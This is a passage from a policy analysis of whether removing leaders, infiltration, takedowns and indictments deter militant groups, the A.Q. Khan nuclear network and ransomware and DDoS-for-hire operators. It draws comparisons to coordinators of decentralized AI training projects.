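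Popular support gives a group money, recruits and places to hide. The leadership of Hamas survived 81 attempts to target it, according to a review of Jordan's book (NDU Press, 2023). Israel killed the group's founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. Hamas, which ran schools and social services, won the Palestinian legislative election in 2006.

Jordan and Price disagree about how size and religion affect whether a group survives losing its leader. Jordan found that removal rarely worked against groups with more than 500 members, and that religious groups were hard to destroy. Price found that size made no difference and that religious groups were almost five times more likely than nationalist ones to end after losing a leader. He thinks this is because followers rely on such leaders to interpret the group's beliefs. After police arrested the leader of Aum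 Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, its membership fell by more than 90 percent.

Leaders are easiest to replace in groups that exist to make money, because the profits attract successors. The cocaine trade survived the killing of Pablo Escobar, head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993. Price also cites a leaked 2010 US customs report, which concluded that removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade.

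Mexico made arresting cartel leaders a central part of its strategy after 2006. Calderón and colleagues (2015) compared places where the government had removed a leader with similar places where it had not. After a removal, cartel killings rose, mostly within six months, and homicides in the general population stayed higher for longer. Removing a leader can break up a cartel, but the fragments and their rivals then fight over the business.

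An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security publication, suggests that a group may take longer to replace a skilled bomb-maker than a charismatic leader, unless it has already trained another bomb-maker.

### Hamas and Hezbollah since 2024

In July 2024 Israel killed Mohammed Deif, the military chief of Hamas, and Ismail Haniyeh, its political leader. In October Israeli soldiers killed Haniyeh's successor, Yahya Sinwar. Hamas kept fighting under the leadership of a committee and negotiated ceasefires in January and October 2025. Jordan's theory predicts roughly this outcome for an old group with a bureaucracy and a base of support.

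Hezbollah is harder to explain. In September 2024 Israel killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and a few days later the man likely to succeed him. Hezbollah appointed Naim Qassem within about a month. In late November it accepted a ceasefire, although it had said it would fight until the war in Gaza ended. It also stayed out of Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. The group survived, as its age and organization would suggest, but it gave up an important demand soon after losing its leaders.

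The killings may have contributed, but Israel had also blown up thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios, destroyed many of its rockets and invaded southern Lebanon. In December 2024, the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria cut Hezbollah's main supply route. Nobody can separate the effect of losing Nasrallah from the effects of these other events. Hezbollah's restraint in June 2025 could have come from fear, weakness or a decision to wait.

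### What would-be leaders elsewhere learn

Most of this research measures disruption, whereas deterrence depends on whether potential leaders, in the same group or elsewhere, decide that the job is too dangerous. Price's findings on natural deaths help separate the two, because a leader's death from natural causes doesn't threaten potential successors. If a group collapses after such a death, deterrence is not the reason. Price also found no reliable difference between killing a leader and capturing one. If fear of death were the main reason groups collapsed, killing should have had the larger effect.

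The most direct evidence on what other groups do after a government removes one group's leader comes from a 2018 study by Yasutaka Tominaga, which PoliSciData's *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others* summarizes. Tominaga combined Price's data with a database of terrorist attacks. Despite the summary's title, he found that captures reduced attacks by other groups but killings did not. The reduction was larger among allies of the group that lost its leader.

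Tominaga interprets this as a signal to other groups about the government's strength. But a captured leader can also tell interrogators about his allies, and those allies may lose weapons, training or money that his group provided. Either would reduce the allies' attacks without deterring them. Because the study counts attacks, it also cannot show whether anyone turned down a leadership position.

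### Coordinators of AI projects

The coordinators of decentralized AI projects are mostly lawful and easy to identify. Prime Intellect, for example, is an American company whose founders and investors are publicly known. In 2024 it coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a language model, on computers in several countries. A government that wanted to stop such a company would ordinarily use subpoenas, sanctions or prosecution. Subpoenas compel people to testify or hand over records, which might identify other contributors. Sanctions forbid banks and suppliers to do business with a person or company. Prosecution can lead to prison, but it requires a crime, and in most countries it is legal to train a model and publish it.

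Such projects look fragile by Jordan's conditions because they are young and small, and few people outside the field depend on them. But Price expects terrorist groups to collapse partly because they have to keep their methods secret, and a lawful project doesn't have to. Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's weights and code, so anyone with enough skill and money can continue the work.

Suppose a court orders a coordinator to stop halfway through a training run. If the coordinator's servers admit the participants and combine their work, the run stops. The contributors also lose their payments and any recent weights the coordinator has not shared. They may lose some expertise too, since keeping many unreliable computers working together takes practice, and the engineers who can do it may be harder to replace than the founder.

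If the coordinator were removed, the contributors would still own their computers, and a new coordinator could restart from the last public copy of the weights. The delay might be weeks or months if someone with the money were willing to take over. Otherwise, the project might end. The dispute between Bittensor and Covenant AI, which trained models over the Bittensor network, suggests that coordinators can also leave without government pressure.

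Deterrence might work better than removal here, because a coordinator who uses his own name is easy to find. In the first section's example, only a penalty above 400 would deter an anonymous actor. If a named coordinator puts the chance of punishment at 0.9, and all else is equal, a penalty of 4.5 is enough. A large fine or the loss of investors might be sufficient. To assure lawful developers that they won't be punished, the law would have to say clearly in advance which models nobody may train or release. Treating lawful developers harshly would probably lead others to work anonymously, which would raise the necessary penalty back above 400.

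Killing AI developers would be unlawful in almost any circumstances. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. During armed conflict, civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and publishing software does not count as fighting. Even the US drone strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the US government linked to terrorist plots, raised serious constitutional concerns about due process.

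Some states kill scientists. Israel, for example, openly killed several of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025, but it regarded them as part of a hostile government's weapons program. A company publishing a general-purpose language model is in a very different position.

Milder measures have legal limits too. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them. A US appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though courts have not settled how far that protection extends to model weights. Prosecutors have tried to hold software developers responsible for what strangers do with their programs, with mixed results.

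Militant leaders and AI developers also differ morally, because a militant leader orders attacks, while a developer's model may do harm only if someone else later decides to misuse it. Many contributors know even less about how the model might be used, since they may only have lent a graphics card. Punishing them all for one person's misuse would be collective punishment.

The best argument for acting against a coordinator is that a particular model, still in training, might help someone kill many people. In that case a government would have good reason to seek an emergency court order to halt the training run and secure the weights before anyone uploads them. Such an order would disrupt the project without requiring the government to treat the coordinator as an enemy.

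## How was the A.Q. Khan nuclear smuggling network broken up?

Smugglers with businesses to lose should be easier to deter than militants. The network that A.Q. Khan ran until 2003 is a good test of this because governments broke it up and much of the record is public.

### What each member did

Khan built Pakistan's uranium-enrichment program from Dutch and German designs for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. He quietly bought the parts, many of them from Europe, and later used the same contacts to sell the technology abroad. According to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the London defense institute RUSI, Iran received drawings and samples in the late 1980s, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya ordered an entire plant.

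Khan's broker was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory. Tahir told Malaysian investigators that he shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases, according to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004).

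Libya wanted 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, far more than Khan could take from Pakistan's old stock. In 2001 Tahir placed an order with Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a Malaysian company with a workshop of about 30 permanent staff. He said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. He sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise the workshop. Tinner took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a component.

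Others supplied what the workshop could not make. Urs's father, Friedrich Tinner, had known Khan since the 1970s and provided valves and other components. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, was responsible for the systems that feed gas into the centrifuges and draw it off. Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges worked on these systems with him in South Africa. Turkish businessmen allegedly sent electrical equipment.

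The Malaysian police described the network as loose, with no rigid hierarchy. They had reason to play down Malaysia's part, since the prime minister's son owned a stake in SCOPE's parent company, as the Taipei Times (2008) reported. But they were probably right that many suppliers did not know what they were making. Most of the parts could also have been used in oil or water-treatment equipment. Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not say for certain from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, so a customs officer with no inside information would have had little chance of recognizing them.

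### Penetrating the network

American and British intelligence picked up hints of Khan's sales during the 1990s and by 2000 recognized an international network, but they chose to watch it. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later said that acting on the first evidence would have removed only the visible part, and the network would have grown back. Libya went on receiving equipment while they waited.

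The agencies also recruited insiders. According to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Friedrich Tinner testified at the family's 2012 trial that he had made the first contact with the CIA and brought in his sons. The family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company on June 18, 2003. News reports put the start of Urs's cooperation in 2000 or 2001. If they are right, the CIA may have had an informant in the Malaysian workshop almost from the beginning.

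The Swiss judges thought the Tinners cooperated mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and because they needed money, since Tahir was paying them late. This is the best evidence in the case that a threat changed an individual member's behavior. The threat worked because the CIA already knew who they were.

In August 2003 the agencies received a tip that the workshop was sending equipment to Libya. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that operatives watched five containers go aboard a ship in Malaysia, a satellite followed the ship to Dubai, and agents saw Khan's associates move the crates to a German-owned vessel, the BBC China.

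President Bush and Tenet approached Pakistan before seizing the cargo because a seizure would have warned Khan. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), an article in a CIA journal, describes how Tenet met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in a New York hotel on September 25. Tenet showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad and told him that Khan had sold them. Many Pakistanis revered Khan as the father of their bomb. Accusing him of selling the nation's secrets was therefore much more damaging than accusing him of spreading nuclear weapons, and it gave Musharraf a reason to act that Pakistanis might accept.

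In early October the BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy. Officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. The shipping papers listed "used machine parts", but the containers held about 25,000 centrifuge components.

The operation was only partly successful. Tahir claimed that another shipment for Libya's program, from a Turkish supplier, stayed aboard the same ship and reached its destination. He also claimed that he sent more equipment two weeks later. The agencies either missed these goods or let them through.

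### Bargaining with Libya

Libya had started talking before the seizure. In March 2003, as the Iraq War began, one of Muammar Gaddafi's sons and his intelligence chief told the British that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons. The talks made no progress for six months, because the Libyans wanted rewards first and the Americans would concede nothing until they could verify disarmament.

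On October 7, 2003, a British officer presented the Libyans with the evidence from the BBC China. They soon agreed to a visit by American and British experts but continued to hide much of the nuclear program. When the two governments confronted them with more evidence in November, the Libyans admitted to a nuclear weapons program and to having weapon designs from Khan. On December 19, Libya publicly renounced nuclear and chemical weapons.

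The seizure probably mattered most as evidence. It let the two governments show how much they knew without exposing all their informants, and it made a partial confession pointless. Gaddafi also wanted foreign investment in his oil industry and an end to his isolation. The war in Iraq may have hurried him. Robert Joseph, the White House official who negotiated the final statement, sensed that the capture of Saddam Hussein three days earlier weighed heavily on the Libyans.

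This was compellence, in Schelling's sense, and it succeeded because Libya met conditions that diffuse actors usually don't. Gaddafi could receive a threat, he ruled territory that the United States had bombed in 1986, and he could order the program to stop. He also wanted assurance, and in October he asked Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer leading the talks, whether he could trust Bush. Kappes said he could if Libya disarmed. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, which has probably made other governments less willing to accept such promises.

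### Light punishment

On February 4, 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television. He received a pardon within a day and then spent several years under house arrest. Khan, who died in 2021, later said he had only followed government orders, a claim Albright and Rietz find hardly credible.

Other governments achieved little more in court. The outcomes below come from Albright and Rietz, South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007), the Mail & Guardian's *Nuclear trial* (2008) and the German broadcaster DW (2012).

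| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Designs and customers | Pardon; several years of house arrest |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Broker | No charge; four years in detention in Malaysia |
| Gotthard Lerch | Gas-handling systems | 5½ years in prison, of which he served 2 |
| Gerhard Wisser | Gas-handling systems | Suspended terms totaling 18 years; three years of correctional supervision; lost €2.8 million and 6 million rand |
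| Daniel Geiges | Gas-handling systems | 13 years, suspended; lost €50,000 and about 74,000 Swiss francs |
| Urs Tinner | Adviser at the Malaysian workshop | 50 months, which he had already served |
| Marco Tinner | The family company's accounts | 41 months, which he had already served |
| Friedrich Tinner | Valves and other components | Two years, suspended |

Albright and Rietz count at least 50 key members of the network, so these eight people are at most a sixth of them. Nobody prosecuted SCOPE's managers, the Libyan buyers or most of the suppliers.

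The Swiss verdict seems a weak deterrent, because anyone considering the same business would have seen a small chance of prison and a large income. By Albright and Rietz's figures, the Tinners received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, although part of that must have paid for goods. The presiding judge said the penalties were as low as the court could go. Albright and Rietz, whose institute had helped the prosecutors, nevertheless argue that the verdict sends a strong message of deterrence.

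The sentences were short partly because infiltrating the network conflicted with punishing its members. The United States wanted to protect the Tinners and its own officers, so it pressed Switzerland not to prosecute. The Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence. The court accepted a plea bargain because a full trial might have collapsed.

As RUSI noted in 2023, no network quite like Khan's has appeared since, but fear of punishment is only one possible explanation. Few people have a state's enrichment technology to sell, and Iran and North Korea bought many parts directly on the international market. Khan was also an unreliable supplier who had to replace some faulty goods, and Libya left much of its purchase in packing crates.

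### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, or PSI, in Kraków on May 31, 2003. It grew partly out of an embarrassing incident in December 2002, when a Spanish warship stopped the So San, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The boarding was legal because North Korea's registry listed no ship of that name, but nobody had a legal basis for seizing the missiles, so the ship continued its voyage.

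States join the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) by endorsing a Statement of Interdiction Principles. They promise to act against shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them and related materials. They also promise to strengthen their own laws and to seriously consider requests to board ships flying their flag. These promises are political, and the PSI has no secretariat or budget of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018).

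The PSI also does not create new legal powers. A government can seize cargo in its ports if the cargo breaks its own laws, so officials look for any violation that would justify a seizure, even a minor one. On the high seas, a warship generally needs consent from a ship's state of registration before boarding it. The United States has signed 11 agreements to speed up consent, most of which give the state of registration two hours to refuse. The PSI does not cover government ships and aircraft, so it could not have stopped the Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missiles from North Korea in 2002.

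Boardings at sea are rare. According to Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, the cases American officials disclosed in 2008 involved denied export licenses, customs stops and refusals to let aircraft fly over a country. Nobody outside government can count the successes reliably. An American official claimed in 2006 that the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) had helped stop more than 30 shipments, but governments might have stopped some of these anyway.

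The Proliferation Security Initiative has continued to grow, and its *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names, including Libya, Malaysia, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Pakistan and South Africa, where some of Khan's main associates worked, are not on the list, and neither are China, India and Russia. The United States also still relies on older rules, such as the right to visit a stateless ship, which it used to board a sanctioned tanker in the Indian Ocean in June 2026, according to AFP's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean*.

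### Who deserves credit for the BBC China?

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser and later secretary of state, repeatedly called the seizure a PSI success. But John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, told Boese in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that the operation was separate from PSI and came from earlier efforts to track Khan. A foreign official said it was "in the spirit of PSI" but not a PSI operation. Rice then said only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action". Arms Control Wonk's *Did You Get That Memo?* (2005) pointed out that an article under her name soon repeated the stronger claim.

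Kappes credited the PSI with getting the ship into harbor, and his view deserves some weight because he had no obvious need to defend it. Germany and Italy were both early members, and their recent promise to cooperate may have made them quicker to agree. But they already had the legal powers they used, and the United States reportedly just asked the German shipping company to divert the vessel. The PSI probably made the diversion easier, though the informants and surveillance that made the seizure possible were in place before the PSI existed.

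### Resolution 1540

The case also exposed a gap in Malaysian law. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law there, because the nuclear licensing act did not cover the parts. The aluminum SCOPE used was not a controlled material either.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials on its territory. States must police their borders, regulate exports and goods in transit, and outlaw attempts by private groups to obtain such weapons. The resolution is binding, unlike the PSI, but it gives nobody the authority to enforce it. An American draft had called on states to "interdict" shipments if necessary. China objected, and the final text asks states to cooperate to prevent illicit trafficking. The resolution's effect on a smuggler depends on whether the government where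 he works passes a good law and enforces it.

### What a software project lacks

Governments broke up Khan's network mainly by infiltrating it and then bargaining with the states at either end of its supply chain. Three features of the network made this possible, and a group that develops software may have none of them.

The Khan network sold scarce, physical goods. Making them took special machines and 300 tons of aluminum, and delivering them took a ship, so each step gave someone a chance to watch or intervene. Training an AI model also requires hardware, and people smuggle AI chips, but the finished model is a file that can be copied and sent online.

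The network also had few important suppliers. Khan depended on engineers he had known for decades, so recruiting one family revealed a great deal. Members of an open software project keep much less secret, and an informant among them might learn only what they had already published.

Finally, the network's customers had territory, so Washington and London could offer Gaddafi a bargain, and once he accepted it, Libya's equipment left the country. No government could make such a bargain on behalf of everyone who downloads an AI model.

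Digital files were the hardest part to recover, even in Khan's case. The Swiss government destroyed about 900,000 of them, but enough copies survived elsewhere for prosecutors to rebuild their case. Albright and Rietz reported a suspicion that the Tinners still had secret centrifuge and weapon designs.

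## Do takedowns and indictments deter ransomware groups?

Ransomware groups deal in software and stolen logins, so officials can't unload their goods at a port, as they could with Khan's suppliers in Italy. Many members also live in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Police in Europe and North America have still infiltrated several of the largest groups since 2022, and researchers have measured what happened afterward.

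### How the business works

Most ransomware groups copy a victim's files before encrypting them. They offer to sell the victim the key and threaten to publish the files on a leak site, a website where they list victims who have not paid. Some attackers now steal files without encrypting them.

Developers, affiliates, access brokers and launderers each do part of the work of ransomware. Developers run the leak site and rent the software to affiliates. LockBit, the largest group in 2023, kept 20 percent of each ransom and left the rest to the affiliate, according to Trend Micro's *Auswirkungen der Operation Cronos auf LockBit*. Access brokers sell affiliates a way into already breached networks. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, the usual form of ransom payment, estimates in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that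 these brokers took in at least $14 million in 2025. Launderers then turn the ransom into money that the group can spend.

Most people in ransomware groups know one another only by nickname. An affiliate cannot sue a developer who steals his share, so the business depends on reputation.

Russia usually leaves ransomware groups alone as long as they don't attack Russian targets. In January 2022 it arrested members of one gang, REvil, at the United States' request, but the cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

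### What ended four large groups

Conti broke up without a police raid. In February 2022 the group declared its support for the Russian government, and within days someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. It continued its attacks for a few months, most famously against the government of Costa Rica. In May it shut down its servers, and its members moved to other groups.

The FBI got inside Hive's network in July 2022 and spent about seven months secretly passing decryption keys to victims. The Justice Department estimated that this saved them roughly $130 million in ransoms. The FBI then worked with German and Dutch police to seize the servers. This was denial rather than punishment, since Hive's affiliates kept attacking but earned much less. A new group soon appeared with much of Hive's code, which it claimed to have bought.

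BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, shows how a takedown can backfire. In December 2023 the FBI seized its leak site and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. The group's administrators responded by allowing affiliates to attack hospitals, which had officially been off limits. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the United States, and its owner paid a $22 million ransom. The administrators kept the affiliate's share, put up a fake police notice and vanished. The affiliate still had the stolen data, and a newer group soon demanded a second ransom for it.

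Operation Cronos, the action against LockBit, was the most ambitious of these. On February 19, 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners took over the group's servers and leak site. They then used the site to publish their own announcements, with countdown clocks like those LockBit had used for its victims.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that, of the 194 affiliates listed on LockBit's servers, 148 had built attacks and 119 had negotiated with victims. Of those who negotiated, 39 appeared never to have received a ransom. Another 75 never negotiated, so 114 of the 194 seem to have earned nothing. Someone thinking of joining such a group would probably not have guessed this, and learning it lowers their estimate of s, the chance of success, without any threat.

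LockBit was back online within a week of the takedown. Its new leak site looked busy partly because the group had relisted old victims and claimed other people's attacks. The NCA estimated that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73 percent, and GBHackers (2024) reports that the agency counted 69 active affiliates afterwards. The NCA had a reason to report success because it was assessing its own operation, but independent figures from 2026 also suggest a decline. LockBit was not among the five most common attackers in the cases that Coveware, a ransom negotiation company, saw in the second quarter of that year.

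### What the payment figures show

The totals below are Chainalysis's estimates, as reported in IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, The Hacker News' *Ransomware Extortion* (2025) and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The shares of victims who paid come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The 2023 and 2024 counts of claimed victims come from Freed's *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (2025), and the 2025 count comes from TodayOnChain's *Ransomware Attacks Rose 50% in 2025 According to Chainalysis Report*.

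| Year | Ransoms paid, first estimate | Later estimate | Victims who paid | Attacks or claimed victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million | 78.9% | – |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 72.2% | 4,400 |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 63.8% | 4,634 |
| 2025 | $820 million | about $900 million expected | 28.8% | nearly 8,000 |

Ransom payments clearly fell in 2024 but may not have fallen in 2025. Victims paid $492 million in the first half of 2024 and $321 million in the second. LockBit and BlackCat had both broken down by March of that year. Headlines in early 2026 reported a further 8 percent fall, but they compared a first estimate for 2025 with a later one for 2024. Every first estimate in the table has risen or is likely to, and if the 2025 estimate rises to about $900 million, payments did not fall that year. TRM Labs, a rival tracing company, estimates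 that ransoms totaled about $850 million in 2025, roughly the same as the year before, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

The victim counts are weaker evidence. The last column combines two sources, and Chainalysis reported a rise of 50 percent in 2025, which is less than the table implies. More importantly, the counts come from leak sites, where the criminals mostly list victims who have not paid. Suppose a group attacked 100 companies a year, and the share that paid fell from 63.8 to 28.8 percent. If it listed every company that refused and no others, its leak site would go from 36 names to 71 without any increase in attacks. Real leak sites are messier, since some groups repost old victims or copy other groups' lists. But a 50 percent rise in claimed victims does not prove that attacks rose by close to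 that much.

Estimates of how many victims pay also seem to conflict. The share of victims paying, as measured by Coveware, fell to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware*, and reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). But the security company Sophos found in its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) that 48 percent of victims paid, about the same as its four-year average.

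Much of the gap arises because Sophos counted only victims whose data attackers had encrypted, which happened in 56 percent of attacks. Multiplying Sophos's payment rate by that share gives about 27 percent of all attacks, close to the other estimates. This does not explain why Coveware's rate keeps falling while Sophos's stays level. That pattern would make sense if more companies now stop attacks early and the rest are as badly affected as before.

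Ransomware groups can also earn high revenue when few victims pay. In the second quarter of 2026, the average ransom payment in Coveware's data rose 176 percent to $1.88 million, while the median halved to $150,000. A few law firms had paid large sums to keep stolen client records private.

### Better evidence from DDoS-for-hire services

There are so few large ransomware groups, and the counts are so poor, that nobody can say with much confidence what effect any one takedown had. The effects of takedowns are clearer for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, a cheaper and more common crime in which many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for $10 or $20 a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

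Researchers can count these attacks almost as they happen. Many booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers, so a team at Cambridge University set up decoy servers that recorded the attempts. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used five years of these records, together with the running totals that booters advertise on their own websites. They modeled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 as

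ln(expected attacks) = a + bt + season + cI

where b is the long-term trend, the season term allows for school holidays, and I equals 1 in the weeks after a police action and 0 otherwise. The change in attacks is then e^c − 1. For the FBI's operation in December 2018 c was −0.393, which means about 32 percent fewer attacks than the trend predicted.

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
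| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter market, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, with other police actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

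The longest effect came when the owner of HackForums, a private website, shut the market after a phone call from an FBI agent. The closure required no arrests. Court cases had no consistent effect, since other sentences during the same years did not visibly change the numbers.

Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below their model's prediction and then matched them to events. With more than a dozen events on their timeline, one or two could match by luck, but the differences between countries make it less likely that all five did. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but did not fall significantly in Russia, where suspects had little reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146 percent, apparently in revenge. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber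 and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from internet providers to study the December 2018 operation and also found a reduction, though a smaller one.

Police advertising may have been the best value. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts shown to people in Britain who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed soon after the adverts stopped. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results, so the British campaign's apparent success may have been due to lucky timing.

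*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of several police methods used together against booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those in business. The NCA had already set up fake booters, which let customers register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more domains.

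Vu's team used four sets of attack data and a record of visits to the seized sites, which now redirected to a page the team hosted. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters came back, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits. Attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks, as new booters opened or customers found other tools. The second wave had no significant effect, and all 11 of the booters it hit returned. The seizures may have caused less of the first drop than these figures suggest, because attacks in the Cambridge data fell by about 39 percent after the seizures and by about 37 percent around the previous Christmas, when there was no special police action.

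The change in people's beliefs about the risk lasted longer. Five years before the seizures, HackForums users had mostly dismissed British police as unskilled. After the seizures, more of them worried about arrest and fewer claimed that booters were legal. The day after the first wave, one operator wrote that police action had made this income too risky, and others offered their code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The seizures therefore deterred some operators, although this had little visible effect on the total number of attacks.

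Ransomware affiliates are much harder to deter than visitors to the seized booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Very few of those visitors hid their internet address, so British or American police could have found many of them. An experienced criminal in Russia knows how to hide and has less to fear if police identify him.

### Why fewer victims pay

Backups and better defenses are the most likely main cause of the fall in the share of victims who pay ransoms, because the fall began so early. By Coveware's count, about 85 percent of victims paid in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*. The rate was 28 percent in the first quarter of 2024, when police seized LockBit's servers in the biggest takedown, and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025, as ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands*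 (2025) reports. Nearly all of the decline had happened by the time of that takedown. The collapses of Hive and Conti came during the decline and may have contributed to it, but they cannot have started it.

Victims have also learned that paying may get them nothing. When police gained access to LockBit's servers in Operation Cronos, they found data from companies that had paid to have it deleted. Many lawyers and consultants had advised payment on the theory that a group would keep its word to protect its reputation. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole data from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid, but a different criminal group turned out to have samples of the data. Backups don't help when an attacker only threatens to publish stolen data, so payment rates in those cases roughly indicate how much victims trust attackers' promises. Among Coveware's clients, the share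 who paid in such cases fell from 19 percent in late 2025 to 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The police contributed to this decline by exposing LockBit, but they account for only part of it.

Sanctions can make paying a ransom illegal. After Conti sided with Moscow, victims' lawyers and insurers worried that paying it might break sanctions on Russia, and the group's income nearly stopped. Because the sanctions discouraged victims from paying, they hurt Conti even though its members were safe at home.

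Fear of punishment does not appear to be driving people out of the ransomware business. TRM Labs identified 93 new ransomware variants in 2025, and some trackers count as many as 85 active groups. Attacks continue because they are profitable. The median ransom in 2025 was about $60,000, of which an affiliate on LockBit's terms would keep $48,000. If 28.8 percent of victims pay, he can expect about $14,000 from each attack, before accounting for his time. The average price of access to a network had dropped to $439 by early 2026. If he thinks each attack adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to prison, prison would have to be as bad for him as losing $14 million before the risk outweighed the expected income. Falling payment rates lower his income from each victim, but while attacks are this cheap he can attack more people.

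Distrust among the criminals probably did more than fear to weaken the large groups. BlackCat's affiliates learned that its administrators might rob them, and LockBit's affiliates learned that its administrators could not keep affiliates' names secret. In the second quarter of 2026, "lone wolf" attackers with no group behind them were the largest category in Coveware's cases, at 17 percent. Distrust could explain this, but so could the wish to keep the whole ransom, and cheap tools have made it easier to work alone. Either way, the large groups lose out, and the small operators who replace them may be harder to find.

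Police have much less distrust to exploit among contributors to an open AI project, since most of them are not waiting for a share of stolen money.

### Indicting people who cannot be arrested

On May 7, 2024, the United States indicted Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, accusing him of leading LockBit under the nickname LockBitSupp. It offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, and he faced asset freezes and travel bans (Hurley, 2024). Khoroshev has denied being LockBitSupp, and Russia is very unlikely to hand him over.

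Although the police could not arrest LockBitSupp, the indictment still took away his anonymity. He plainly valued it, having once offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name. A wealthy man whose name is public in Russia also has to worry about other criminals and about officials who want a share of his money. Before naming him, the police had posted that he had "engaged" with law enforcement. They offered no evidence, so affiliates had to decide whether to believe it.

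Once police publish a name, though, they lose most of their leverage over that person. Khoroshev gains nothing by retiring, because the charges will stand whether or not LockBit attacks anyone again. In the terms of the first section, q, the chance of suffering the penalty even after holding back, is now almost as high as p. An unpublished name is a better threat, and the police withheld many names. LockBit's 194 affiliates could not know whose real names the NCA had or what it would do if they continued.

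Secrecy also helps with arrests. Later in 2024, at France's request, police outside Russia detained an alleged LockBit developer who was on vacation, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*. Suspects who know they have been indicted are less likely to travel. Prosecutors therefore have to choose between a public charge, which warns others, and a sealed one, which may let police arrest the suspect when he travels.

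An indictment without an arrest may even suggest to onlookers that Russia is safe. In practice, it confines a rich person to one country for life, which will bother some people more than others. LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025, sixteen months after the charges.

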